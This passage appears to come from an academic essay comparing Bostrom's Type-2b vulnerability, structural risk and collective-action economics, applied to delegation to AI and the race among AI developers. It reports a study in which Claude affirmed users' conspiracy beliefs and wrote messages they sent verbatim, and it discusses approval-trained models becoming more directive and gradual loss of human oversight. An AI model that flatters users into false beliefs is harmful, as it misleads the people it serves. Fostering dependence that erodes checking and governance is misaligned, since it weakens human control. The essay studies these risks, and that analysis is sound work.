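*P* is the quality of the work, *C* is the effort it takes, and *r* is the advantage of working the same way as others. At first, delegation saves effort and quality doesn't fall. Beyond some point, *P* falls as *n* rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Users who would rather check may still have to delegate, since checking makes them slower than everyone else. Hila calls this outcome lock-in.

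Hila calls the society-wide conflict between delegating and checking a prisoner's dilemma, but his equation doesn't always produce one. Suppose that careful checking takes two hours and produces work worth 100 points, or 50 points an hour. Delegating takes one hour and produces work worth 90 points if few people do it, but 45 if everybody does. Each person also gets a bonus if everyone else works the same way. The table shows one person's score per hour when the bonus is small and when it is large. These numbers are invented, and Hila gives none.

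| What one person does | Bonus of 10 | Bonus of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, as everyone else does | 60 | 100 |
| Delegates while the others check | 90 | 90 |
| Delegates, as everyone else does | 55 | 95 |
| Checks while the others delegate | 50 | 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma when the bonus is small, but a large bonus makes it a coordination game, in which each person does best to check if everyone else is checking. The same force that locks people into delegation could then keep them checking once they had started. A profession might need little enforcement if clients and colleagues all expected checked work, but it would need audits or penalties if they didn't notice whether work had been checked.

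Hila considers lock-in only one of the plausible outcomes. A minority of careful users might persist, especially if people talk openly with colleagues about how to use AI responsibly. Organizations might also notice the damage and impose rules on disclosure and checking. His model treats the strength of those rules as an external input, so delegation cannot weaken the organization that writes them, even though it can make users worse at finding errors.

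### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how delegation affects people in practice, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. An AI model rated each of these dangers in each conversation as absent, mild, moderate or severe. In a test against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a model that always confused "mild" with "moderate" would still meet it.

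Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, which the model flagged in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude assured users that they were right about elaborate conspiracies against them. In other conversations, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Clear signs that a user had acted on a false belief or regretted an action were rarer still, though many people who regret following advice probably never tell the chatbot.

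The study found moderate or severe risks in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development. Programming accounted for around 40 per cent of all the conversations, so these risks were least common in the area where people delegated the most work to AI.

This is only mildly reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because Sharma and colleagues measured something different. They count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to understand the world or act on their values. A programmer who can no longer read the company's code would usually not count, and neither would a workforce that had lost its bargaining power. The harm they looked for falls mainly on the user, so it is a collective action problem only if it spreads.

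The study suggests, but does not test, one way delegation to AI could spread. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the joint work reflects the human partners' values less faithfully. More and more important work could then drift away from what people want before AI replaces them altogether.

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence about incentives. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although they do not know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. If users like being told what to do, a company that trains its models on user approval has a reason to make them more directive. Each step of delegation would then appeal to both the user and the company.

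### When delegation weakens the response

In Bostrom's definition of a Type-2b vulnerability, weak governance is a background condition. In his climate example, driving warms the planet but doesn't make a parliament less able to tax petrol, although lobbying by oil companies might. In the theory of Kulveit and colleagues, delegating to AI causes the harm and also weakens the institutions that would have to stop it.

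Zwetsloot and Dafoe want to address structural risk through collective norms and institutions, which require people to agree on what the problem is, monitor compliance and punish those who break the rules. This makes delegation to AI especially important, because a government that had handed over most of its analysis and enforcement might find all three harder to do independently.

Something similar could happen inside AI companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares them with the organizations behind three technological disasters. It argues that a company can complete every safety test and review and still drift towards failure, because the drift happens through those procedures. If so, a regulator that relied on the company's own checks would learn of the problem late.

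Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates institutions that lose the capacity to govern as they delegate to AI, until they have too little left to recover. This takes 15 to 20 simulated years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards such as procedures for challenging AI decisions. These figures are weak evidence about the real world, because Sahoo built the loss of capacity into the model. But they illustrate how a safeguard that depends on the capacity being lost could delay the outcome without preventing it.

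Bostrom's framework can account for part of this. His definition doesn't specify what kind of damage the many small actions do, so a slight weakening of institutions could count. Suppose that preventing devastation takes governance with a strength of 60 on some scale, and that the world is now at 50. If reforms add one point a year, the world will be safe in ten years. If delegation also removes three points a year, governance will have fallen to 30 by then. By Bostrom's definition, the world is vulnerable today in both cases, which is correct. But the definition doesn't imply that the gap is growing in the second case, so Bostrom would need a theory like Kulveit's to add that.

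The possibility that delegation makes governments stronger is harder to fit into Bostrom's account. AI surveillance could make policing far more effective than it is in the semi-anarchic default condition, and AI systems that made decisions for firms and ministries might not have recognizably human motives. The world could leave that condition, in both its policing and its motives, while ordinary people lost control of their governments.

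Policing and global governance, as Bostrom describes them, are about how well authorities can control what people and states do. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how well people can control the authorities. An automated police force could strengthen the authorities' control over people while weakening people's control over the authorities. Bostrom would not have to call such a change stabilization, since he uses that word only for changes that prevent a catastrophe. He treats despotism as a possible side effect of making the world safer from other threats, whereas in gradual disempowerment unaccountable power is part of how the harm comes about.

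The general idea of structural risk contributes only part of this point. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about how AI changes people's situation would lead someone to look for effects on institutions, whereas Bostrom's definition would not. But neither the one-agent test nor DeepMind's definition implies that institutions will weaken, and the specific mechanism comes from Kulveit and colleagues. An economist could also add this mechanism to Hila's model by changing one assumption, so that the rules on checking weaken as more people delegate.

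## The economics of collective action and the AI race

Economists can draw on decades of work about trade unions, shared pastures and fishing grounds to explain AI racing. More recently, researchers have built models in which AI developers compete for a prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. These models are the strongest versions of the economic account, so a fair comparison with Bostrom's must include them.

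### Olson, Hardin and Ostrom

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson pointed out that a group can still provide what its members want if one member values it enough to pay for all of it. A large shipping company might build a lighthouse alone, even though small fishing boats would use it for free. The largest member then carries more than its share of the cost, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. Groups without such a member need rewards or penalties that depend on whether each person contributes. A union, for example, can reserve its insurance scheme for members or get an employer to hire only members.

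The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a related argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow gets everything the cow is worth, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding cows until the grass is gone. Hardin expected appeals to conscience to fail and favoured "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which could be as mild as a tax. Safety from a shared catastrophe is more like street lighting than grass, because one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's, whereas a cow uses up the grass it eats. But a developer who cuts corners has the same incentive as the herdsman, because both keep all of the gain and bear only part of the harm.

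Many real commons have rules, unlike Hardin's pasture. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Anyone could check this by counting cows. Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations with others that had collapsed. The lasting ones tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users helped make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences.

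Frontier AI developers are few and know one another well, and on both Olson's and Ostrom's accounts this should help them cooperate. They seem less likely to meet Ostrom's other conditions. A company cannot inspect a rival's research as easily as a villager can count a neighbor's cows, and new or foreign developers can join the race without agreeing to anything. Developers might also be unable to correct a bad rule after a catastrophe, whereas Ostrom's villagers could correct theirs the following summer.

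Even selfish players can come to cooperate when they play repeatedly. Hila cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had computer programs play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. A program called tit-for-tat did well by cooperating in the first round and then copying its opponent's previous move. An opponent that cheats tit-for-tat gains in that round but loses in the next, when tit-for-tat retaliates. Among AI developers, the threat of retaliation works only if they notice cheating in time to respond.

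### Ten developers and a safety step

Suppose ten developers can each skip a safety step. Skipping gains a developer 3 but adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster in which each of the ten would lose 100. One per cent of 100 is 1, so the developer bears an expected loss of 1, and the other nine bear 9 between them. Since 3 is more than 1, the developer skips. All ten do the same, the chance of disaster rises by ten points, and each has an expected result of 3 minus 10, or minus 7. If all ten had taken the step, each would have had zero.

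This is a prisoner's dilemma, because skipping leaves a developer 2 better off whatever the others do. Any charge above 2 would therefore deter them all. A charge of 9 would make each developer that skips pay for all the harm it does to its rivals, as economists since Arthur Pigou have recommended for externalities. The higher charge matters if some developers gain more than others. A developer that gained 6 from skipping would still skip under a charge of 3, although it would do a total harm of 10 to the group. With a charge of 9, only developers that gained more than 10 would skip.

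The example also illustrates Olson's point about large members. If one company owned four of the ten developers, it would gain 3 but lose 4 each time one of them skipped a step, so it would stop skipping even without a charge. The other six developers would keep skipping, and each would end up at 3 − 6 = −3, while each of the company's four would end up at −6. The company's caution would make everyone safer, but its rivals would gain more from it than the company would.

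People outside the industry would suffer from the disaster too. Suppose that skipping a step earned each developer 12 instead of 3. If all ten skipped, each would gain 12 and lose 10, so the developers would have no reason to agree to stop. Now suppose the disaster would also cost everyone else 10,000 in total. The extra ten points of risk would cost the public 1,000, while the industry would gain only 20. A deal among developers can therefore solve their own collective action problem and still leave this externality in place. The charge for each skipped step would have to be 109 to cover both harms, with 9 for the rivals and 100 for the public.

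### Developers who can respond to each other

None of the ten developers gains by being ahead of another, so they are not really racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of a race in which teams give up some safety to finish first. In the model, extra teams and greater hostility between teams could increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so could better information about one another's capabilities. Bostrom had therefore helped to describe the AI race in ordinary game-theoretic terms before he published the vulnerable world hypothesis.

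Each team in that model decides only once how much safety to give up, so no team can reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, anywhere from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The risk can grow with the gap, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount.

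Firms "pace" when they advance together at the speed of safety research. Whether they pace or race depends on how dangerous a race would be. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race exactly as costly as the actual, changing rate does. In one of their examples, safety research moves at half of full speed, each unit of a firm's own progress adds 2 to the growth of its profits, and each unit of its rival's progress subtracts 1. This example gives the following results.

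| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into | What both firms prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Pacing |

These limits come from comparing the hazard with the effect of racing on profit growth. A firm that races makes an extra half unit of progress in each period. If both firms race, their profit growth rises by ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so racing leaves them both worse off if the hazard is above 0.5. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up ½ × 2 = 1, so it loses more than it gains if the hazard is below 1.

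Between the two limits, the firms are playing a coordination game, like the households whose contractor would put up lights only if all of them paid. Each firm does best to pace if the other will respond in kind, and to race if the other will race regardless. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead could slow down until its rival catches up, after which both would race. This would earn it 0.3396 for each unit of its present profits, compared with 0.3448 if it raced at once, so the firm races even though it gains only about 1.5 per cent by doing so.

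When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms have no collective action problem, because both are better off racing, though the public may be much worse off. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. They note that firms would find pacing easier if they cared about other people's losses.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gives up less by slowing down to match it. If safety research moved at nine tenths of full speed, the limits in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. If safety research starts far behind, the leading firm may race forever, because waiting for the research to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in the meantime.

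Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress until they release a product. In this example, a firm that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead equal to three months' work at full speed before its rival noticed. The rival could then race too, but it would stay behind. At middling levels of risk, firms will therefore keep pacing themselves only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. An outside evaluator who could see unreleased models would shorten that delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can increase the danger. The results probably differ because the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned.

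### When shared ruin drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion from a model in which two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first takes all or most of the prize, but an unsafe system ruins both players, whichever of them deployed it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, both players are ruined and each loses 1,000. The player who deploys first can expect 80 from the prize, minus 200 for the risk of ruin and 10 for deployment, a total of minus 130. The other player gets none of the prize and faces the same risk of ruin, so can expect minus 200. Deploying first has a negative expected payoff, but it is 70 better than coming second. The expected loss from ruin is the same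 for both players, so its size does not affect this difference.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players would deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. With these numbers, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. Someone seeking the best combined result for the two players would wait until the prize was worth 512.5, because an unsafe system would ruin both of them.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a player who holds back will suffer the rival's deployment anyway, at the same level of danger. Tan compares going first only with going second, although both players would do better if neither deployed, since each would then have a payoff of zero. Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time. If holding back meant that the rival's system arrived later and was 90 per cent likely to be safe, coming second would mean an expected loss of 100,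 and waiting would be better than deploying first.

Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Players in that model decide whether to race, whereas Tan's players are already racing and each expects the other to continue. The disagreement is mostly about whether developers can still influence one another. If they can, they might avoid the situation Tan models, but otherwise a developer has little reason to hold back to prevent a disaster it expects to happen anyway.

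A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an additional reason to hurry. Suppose that in the same example each player thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. The expected loss from ruin if the rival goes first is now 300 instead of 200, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170. The risk of ruin no longer cancels out of the comparison, and fear of it makes both players deploy sooner, although they cannot both be right about whose system is safer.

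Tan proposes making the first player post a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the ten-developer example, a charge equal to the harm to rivals was enough because each developer already counted its own loss. Tan's players don't count their own losses, since they expect to be ruined either way, so the penalty has to cover both players' losses, which total 2,000 in the two-player example. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks smaller deposits would still help, especially against survivable disasters. The 2,000 figure assumes that the player loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. If it lost the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's description of the scheme implies, 400 would be enough.

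Another remedy is to share the prize. With these numbers, the second player would have to receive about 49 per cent of it for the first to wait as long as the pair would want. Tan recommends combining this with deposits and inspections that show each side how close the other is to deploying. Inspections alone could keep both sides from rushing for years, then set off a sprint once they showed that a rival was nearly ready.

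### How much each pressure adds to the race

Tan's players choose when to deploy, but developers also choose how fast to work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the reasons they might work too fast. Gan models three companies going through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between research that makes its models more capable, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

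Slowing down reduces risk by giving safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also adds risk by keeping dangerous systems in use for more months. In Gan's main case, the reduction is usually larger. A lab therefore keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay would reduce the total risk by more than some minimum amount, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle. Labs with higher hurdles slow down less, which makes the race faster.

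Three things raise the hurdle. The first is discounting, because labs prefer to have money sooner. The second is competition for commercial leadership, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The third is what Gan calls the hazard externality, meaning that a lab bears only a third of the harm its speed does to the industry, just as each of the ten developers bore a tenth.

The externality multiplies the other two pressures. Discounting alone sets a hurdle of 0.25 per cent a month. The contest would raise it to 2.75 per cent for a lab that counted all the harm it caused, but a lab counts only a third of that harm, so the hurdle triples to about 8.3 per cent. The table gives the results for each combination.

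| What influences the labs | Hurdle (per cent a month) | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, contest and externality (racing) | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting alone (a common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set the same research share for every lab and served their joint interests.

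The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of that improvement. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 25 per cent instead of 75, the average would fall to 44 per cent, and the externality would matter more than the contest.

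Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and some of the results follow from the choice of inputs. The 75 per cent is a judgement Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that the contest is that strong. The required strength is not absurd, since it would give a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals a 55 per cent chance of winning.

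If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race, in which labs settle on half their computing power, however strong the contest between them. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys do not refute the calibration, because they did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general. But someone who thinks the danger is modest has little reason to rely on Gan's percentages.

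In Gan's model, the risk rises sharply with the number of labs. Two racing labs would use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four labs would use 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent chance. This fits Olson's view that small groups find cooperation easier, but it partly reflects Gan's assumption that the danger from the whole industry at any given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab brought its own danger, each lab could respond by doing less research, although the total risk would still rise in the cases Gan calculated.

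One lab's restraint helps, though less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slowed to the speed of the common rule, the others would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A fall of 18 percentage points is hard to describe as leaving the danger basically unchanged, which is what the one-agent test for structural risk requires.

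Gan also argues that a voluntary promise to go slowly would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a promise if the risk is high enough. The results differ because labs in Gan's model each choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they cannot threaten to speed up if a rival does. Real companies can change their plans, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's approach, but Fudenberg and Koh's result also requires companies to see what their rivals are doing.

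If the labs in Gan's model published all their capabilities research immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Every discovery would advance all the labs equally, so none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own work. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source. In practice, releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

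The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but not speed. Under the model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster. It could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its spending on safety from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs did not also respond by moving three quarters of their computing power into capability research. With the same spending on safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, so these figures do not include the benefit of an auditor catching a serious fault in time.

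The common rule in these calculations is best for the labs, but not necessarily for anyone else. Gan leaves out the benefits of better AI to customers and the losses to the public from a catastrophe. Including the public's losses would favour a slower pace, while including customers' benefits could favour a faster one.

### Racing in the laboratory

In models, players calculate what is best for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do, in which participants recruited online played in pairs. Each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent earned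 2.4, while the opponent earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1.

Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average race took nine rounds. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or half of it after a tie. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

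Whether the players faced a dilemma depended on the maximum risk of a setback. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 9 plus half the prize, or 59. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn 68 if they avoided a setback. Their expected payoff would be about 61 each with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 with 60 per cent and 7 with 90 per cent. Always choosing Unsafe was therefore slightly better for the pair than always choosing Safe in the low-risk group, and much worse in the other two.

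Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 per cent. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had chosen Safe in the previous round, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. This resembles tit-for-tat and suggests that one careless developer could make others careless too.

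The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment could not show whether people would have been more careful without one.

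A more important limit for the AI race is that the risk in the experiment was private. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and it never affected the loser. Players could harm each other by winning the prize but not by causing a disaster, so the experiment leaves out the shared loss that creates the problem in the ten-developer example and in the models of Fudenberg and Koh, Tan, and Gan. People might take more care if their choices endangered others, or less if they bore only part of the loss. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit, and their results cannot show which is more likely.

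A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had language models play the same game. It compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Behaviour varied widely from person to person, but most of the models kept to a narrow range.

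The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Giving it the arithmetic for the current round changed how it played later in the race. The seven models in the main comparison may track the game better, but the test did not cover them.

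The model's instructions could also reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 per cent of its decisions when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as liking risk, these figures became 50 and 63 per cent. Pham and colleagues treat all these results as exploratory, but a company that delegated safety decisions to an AI system might get very different choices depending on which model it used and how it described the job.

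## Whether Type-2b is only a new name

Economists can model a race that ends in shared ruin without mentioning urns or vulnerable worlds. A sceptic could therefore argue that calling something a Type-2b vulnerability merely relabels it:

1. Every Type-2b vulnerability is a collective action problem.
2. Whatever follows from the label also follows from describing the situation as a collective action problem with very large losses and weak governance.
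3. The label therefore identifies no new mechanism and is only a new name.

Much of Bostrom's language supports this. In his "worse global warming" scenario, he expects some states to "free-ride" on other states' efforts to cut emissions, and he wants institutions that could manage "the very worst kinds of tragedy of the commons". The comparison between climate change and a commons is much older than his paper. According to Scientific American's *Climate Change Is a Fourfold Tragedy*, it appears in a 1980 paper by Chen, Winter and Bergman. People can describe AI racing in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues write that taking part in an AI race may serve each participant's short-term interests but leaves humanity worse off.

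### Who suffers and who knows

A Type-2b vulnerability need not be a collective action problem, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require that the people who act would have been better off coordinating. Suppose a billion people in rich countries each save £300 a year by using a new technology whose side effects eventually kill 1.3 billion people elsewhere. This meets every clause of the definition, but the users would gain nothing by agreeing to stop unless they cared about the victims.

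The victims might also belong to a later generation. Bostrom remarks that if a catastrophe were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones had died. The harm from delegating to AI could be delayed like this if the first people to delegate kept enough influence for their own lifetimes, and only their grandchildren found that they could not regain it.

The sceptic can repair the argument by saying that every Type-2b vulnerability is either a collective action problem or an externality. The sceptic gives up little by doing so, because economists have long studied both.

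Type-2b cases are harder to describe as collective-action problems when people don't know they are doing damage. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in fridges from about 1930 and later in spray cans, but chemists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Bostrom suggests a variant of "worse global warming" in which industry used CFCs on a far greater scale and they had dramatic, delayed effects on the climate. While nobody knew about those effects, even a perfectly coordinated world would have had no reason to ban the gases. The Type-2b definition would still fit from the start, because it requires that people have incentives to do slight damage, and they can have those incentives without knowing about the damage.

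A broader definition of collective action would cover this case. In the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Robert de Neufville summarizes a primer he wrote with Seth Baum and uses the term where "outcomes will depend on the efforts of many different actors". The outcome for the ozone layer did depend on many people who bought fridges. But the sound of an orchestra also depends on the efforts of many people, so this definition makes "collective action problem" a much less informative label.

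### Translating the definition into economics

The sceptic's other premise is easier to defend. Suppose that four billion people each save £300 by doing something that together costs the world £500 trillion, about half of world output for a little over a decade. Each person does £125,000 of damage on average, but if the loss falls evenly on eight billion people, their own share of it is less than a hundredth of a penny. Since nobody can stop them, they all go ahead.

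This description reproduces Bostrom's definition using only private gains, external costs and a lack of enforcement. It also clarifies his phrase "slightly damaging". The damage from one act is slight compared with the devastation of a civilization, but here it is more than 400 times what the person gains.

The definition of Type-2b refers to a level of technology, so it directs attention to inventions that change what people gain by doing harm. That focus is easy to lose in a payoff table, which describes one situation at a time. But an economist can change a number in the table and recalculate the result, as Fudenberg and Koh did when they modeled faster safety research.

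Governance can fail at two levels, so it also takes some care to translate into collective-action terms. In Bostrom's climate example, drivers within a country free ride on one another, and so do countries. A state that could catch every polluter would still need other states to adopt similar rules. An economist can describe this as one collective action problem inside another.

The translation works, and the sceptic is right that Type-2b identifies no new mechanism. The category is too broad to identify a single mechanism, since it covers both the drivers' prisoner's dilemma and the runaway mob's coordination game. But the label may still be more than a new name, because identifying a mechanism is only one of the four ways a description can add something.

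### Six cases under three accounts

The table shows how each account classifies six cases, beginning with the least contentious.

| Case | Bostrom's typology | Structural risk | Collective action problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats deplete a local fishery | Not a vulnerability, because the loss is too small | Yes | Yes |
| Railway timetables hasten mobilization in 1914 | Resembles Type-2a, but the loss is too small | Yes for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, though the one-agent test is doubtful | Yes, if every government preferred peace |
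| "Worse global warming" | Type-2b | Yes | Yes |
| Firms hand decisions to AI because rivals do, knowing the harm | Type-2b, if the total harm is devastating | Yes | Yes, if the firms share the harm |
| People delegate to AI and nobody foresees the harm | Type-2b or Type-0, if the harm is devastating | Yes | Not until someone discovers the harm |
| A developer with no rival accepts a risk the public would refuse | Closest to Type-2a | No, on the one-agent test | Not among developers, but possibly among the public |

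An economist, or someone who thinks in terms of structural risk, would see the fishery and "worse global warming" as the same kind of problem, because each person gains by taking a little more and one person's restraint achieves almost nothing. Bostrom separates them only by the size of the loss. This leaves open whether a larger loss also changes how people behave.

The 1914 case has the form of a Type-2a vulnerability, because a few powerful governments each had a reason to mobilize first, but it falls far short of Bostrom's threshold. It also fits the one-agent test poorly, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it as their main illustration. So few governments were involved that if one had waited a week, the others might have had time to negotiate.

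AI racing raises the same difficulty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that most of the risks are present even if only one's adversary is racing, but one's own actions affect how likely the adversary is to race. If so, a single developer or government can change the risk by changing its behaviour, and the race is less purely structural than it seems.

For the economist, whether 1914 was a collective action problem depends on what the governments wanted. If they all preferred peace but feared being caught unprepared, it was. Some historians think that German leaders were willing to start a war, in which case coordination would not have been enough to prevent one.

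All three accounts can describe firms that knowingly hand too many decisions to AI. Suppose each firm saves money by replacing its junior staff with AI, and in ten years none of them can find experienced managers. The firms would have been better off if they had all agreed to keep training people.

The accounts differ more when nobody foresees the harm. People who would all have agreed to delegate seem to fit Type-0, Bostrom's category for bad luck. But they are also a great many actors with ordinary incentives to do slight damage, as in Type-2b, and Bostrom does not say which type takes priority.

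One way to tell Type-0 from Type-2b is to ask what people would do if they learned of the harm. If they would stop on their own, ignorance was the whole problem and Type-0 is the better description. If they would carry on because everyone else did, there was also a Type-2b vulnerability they hadn't seen. CFCs are closer to the second case, because governments still needed a treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, after chemists had found the danger. The distinction matters in practice because people who don't know that delegation is harming them need research and monitoring first, and may still need an agreement afterwards.

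A developer without rivals is an even harder case. Suppose it would earn £10 billion from a system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing the £500 trillion disaster described above. The expected loss to the public is £50 billion. The risk would disappear if this one developer stopped, so the case fails the one-agent test, although a structural perspective might still help explain why the law allowed the project. There are no other developers to coordinate with, so the remaining economic problem is an externality.

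A collective action problem then reappears among the victims. Eight billion people could pay the developer £20 billion to stop. This would cost each of them £2.50 and spare them an expected loss of £6.25, and the developer would be £10 billion better off. But no one person's £2.50 would determine whether the developer stopped, so each would rather leave the payment to others. Olson's point that large groups find it hard to organize applies to the public, though not to the developer.

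Bostrom would probably still call the lone developer's case a coordination failure. He uses the term "coordination problem" for cases in which someone takes a global risk for private profit or prestige, and he notes that the people who fund physics experiments may value curiosity more, and safety less, than the public does. On this broad usage the lone developer belongs with Type-2a. But readers can learn from the economist's description, and not from the label, that a treaty among developers would be useless and that the public would need a regulator or a liability law.

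### Whether a combination of old parts can be useful

Someone who accepts the translation into economics could still defend the label "Type-2b". A hurricane is a tropical storm with sustained winds of at least 119 kilometres an hour. No new physical process begins at that speed, and a forecaster could report the wind speed instead, but the word is useful because people need to board up their windows or leave when a storm is that strong. Type-2b could likewise pick out the collective action problems bad enough to justify drastic remedies, and Bostrom set the threshold where he did for that reason.

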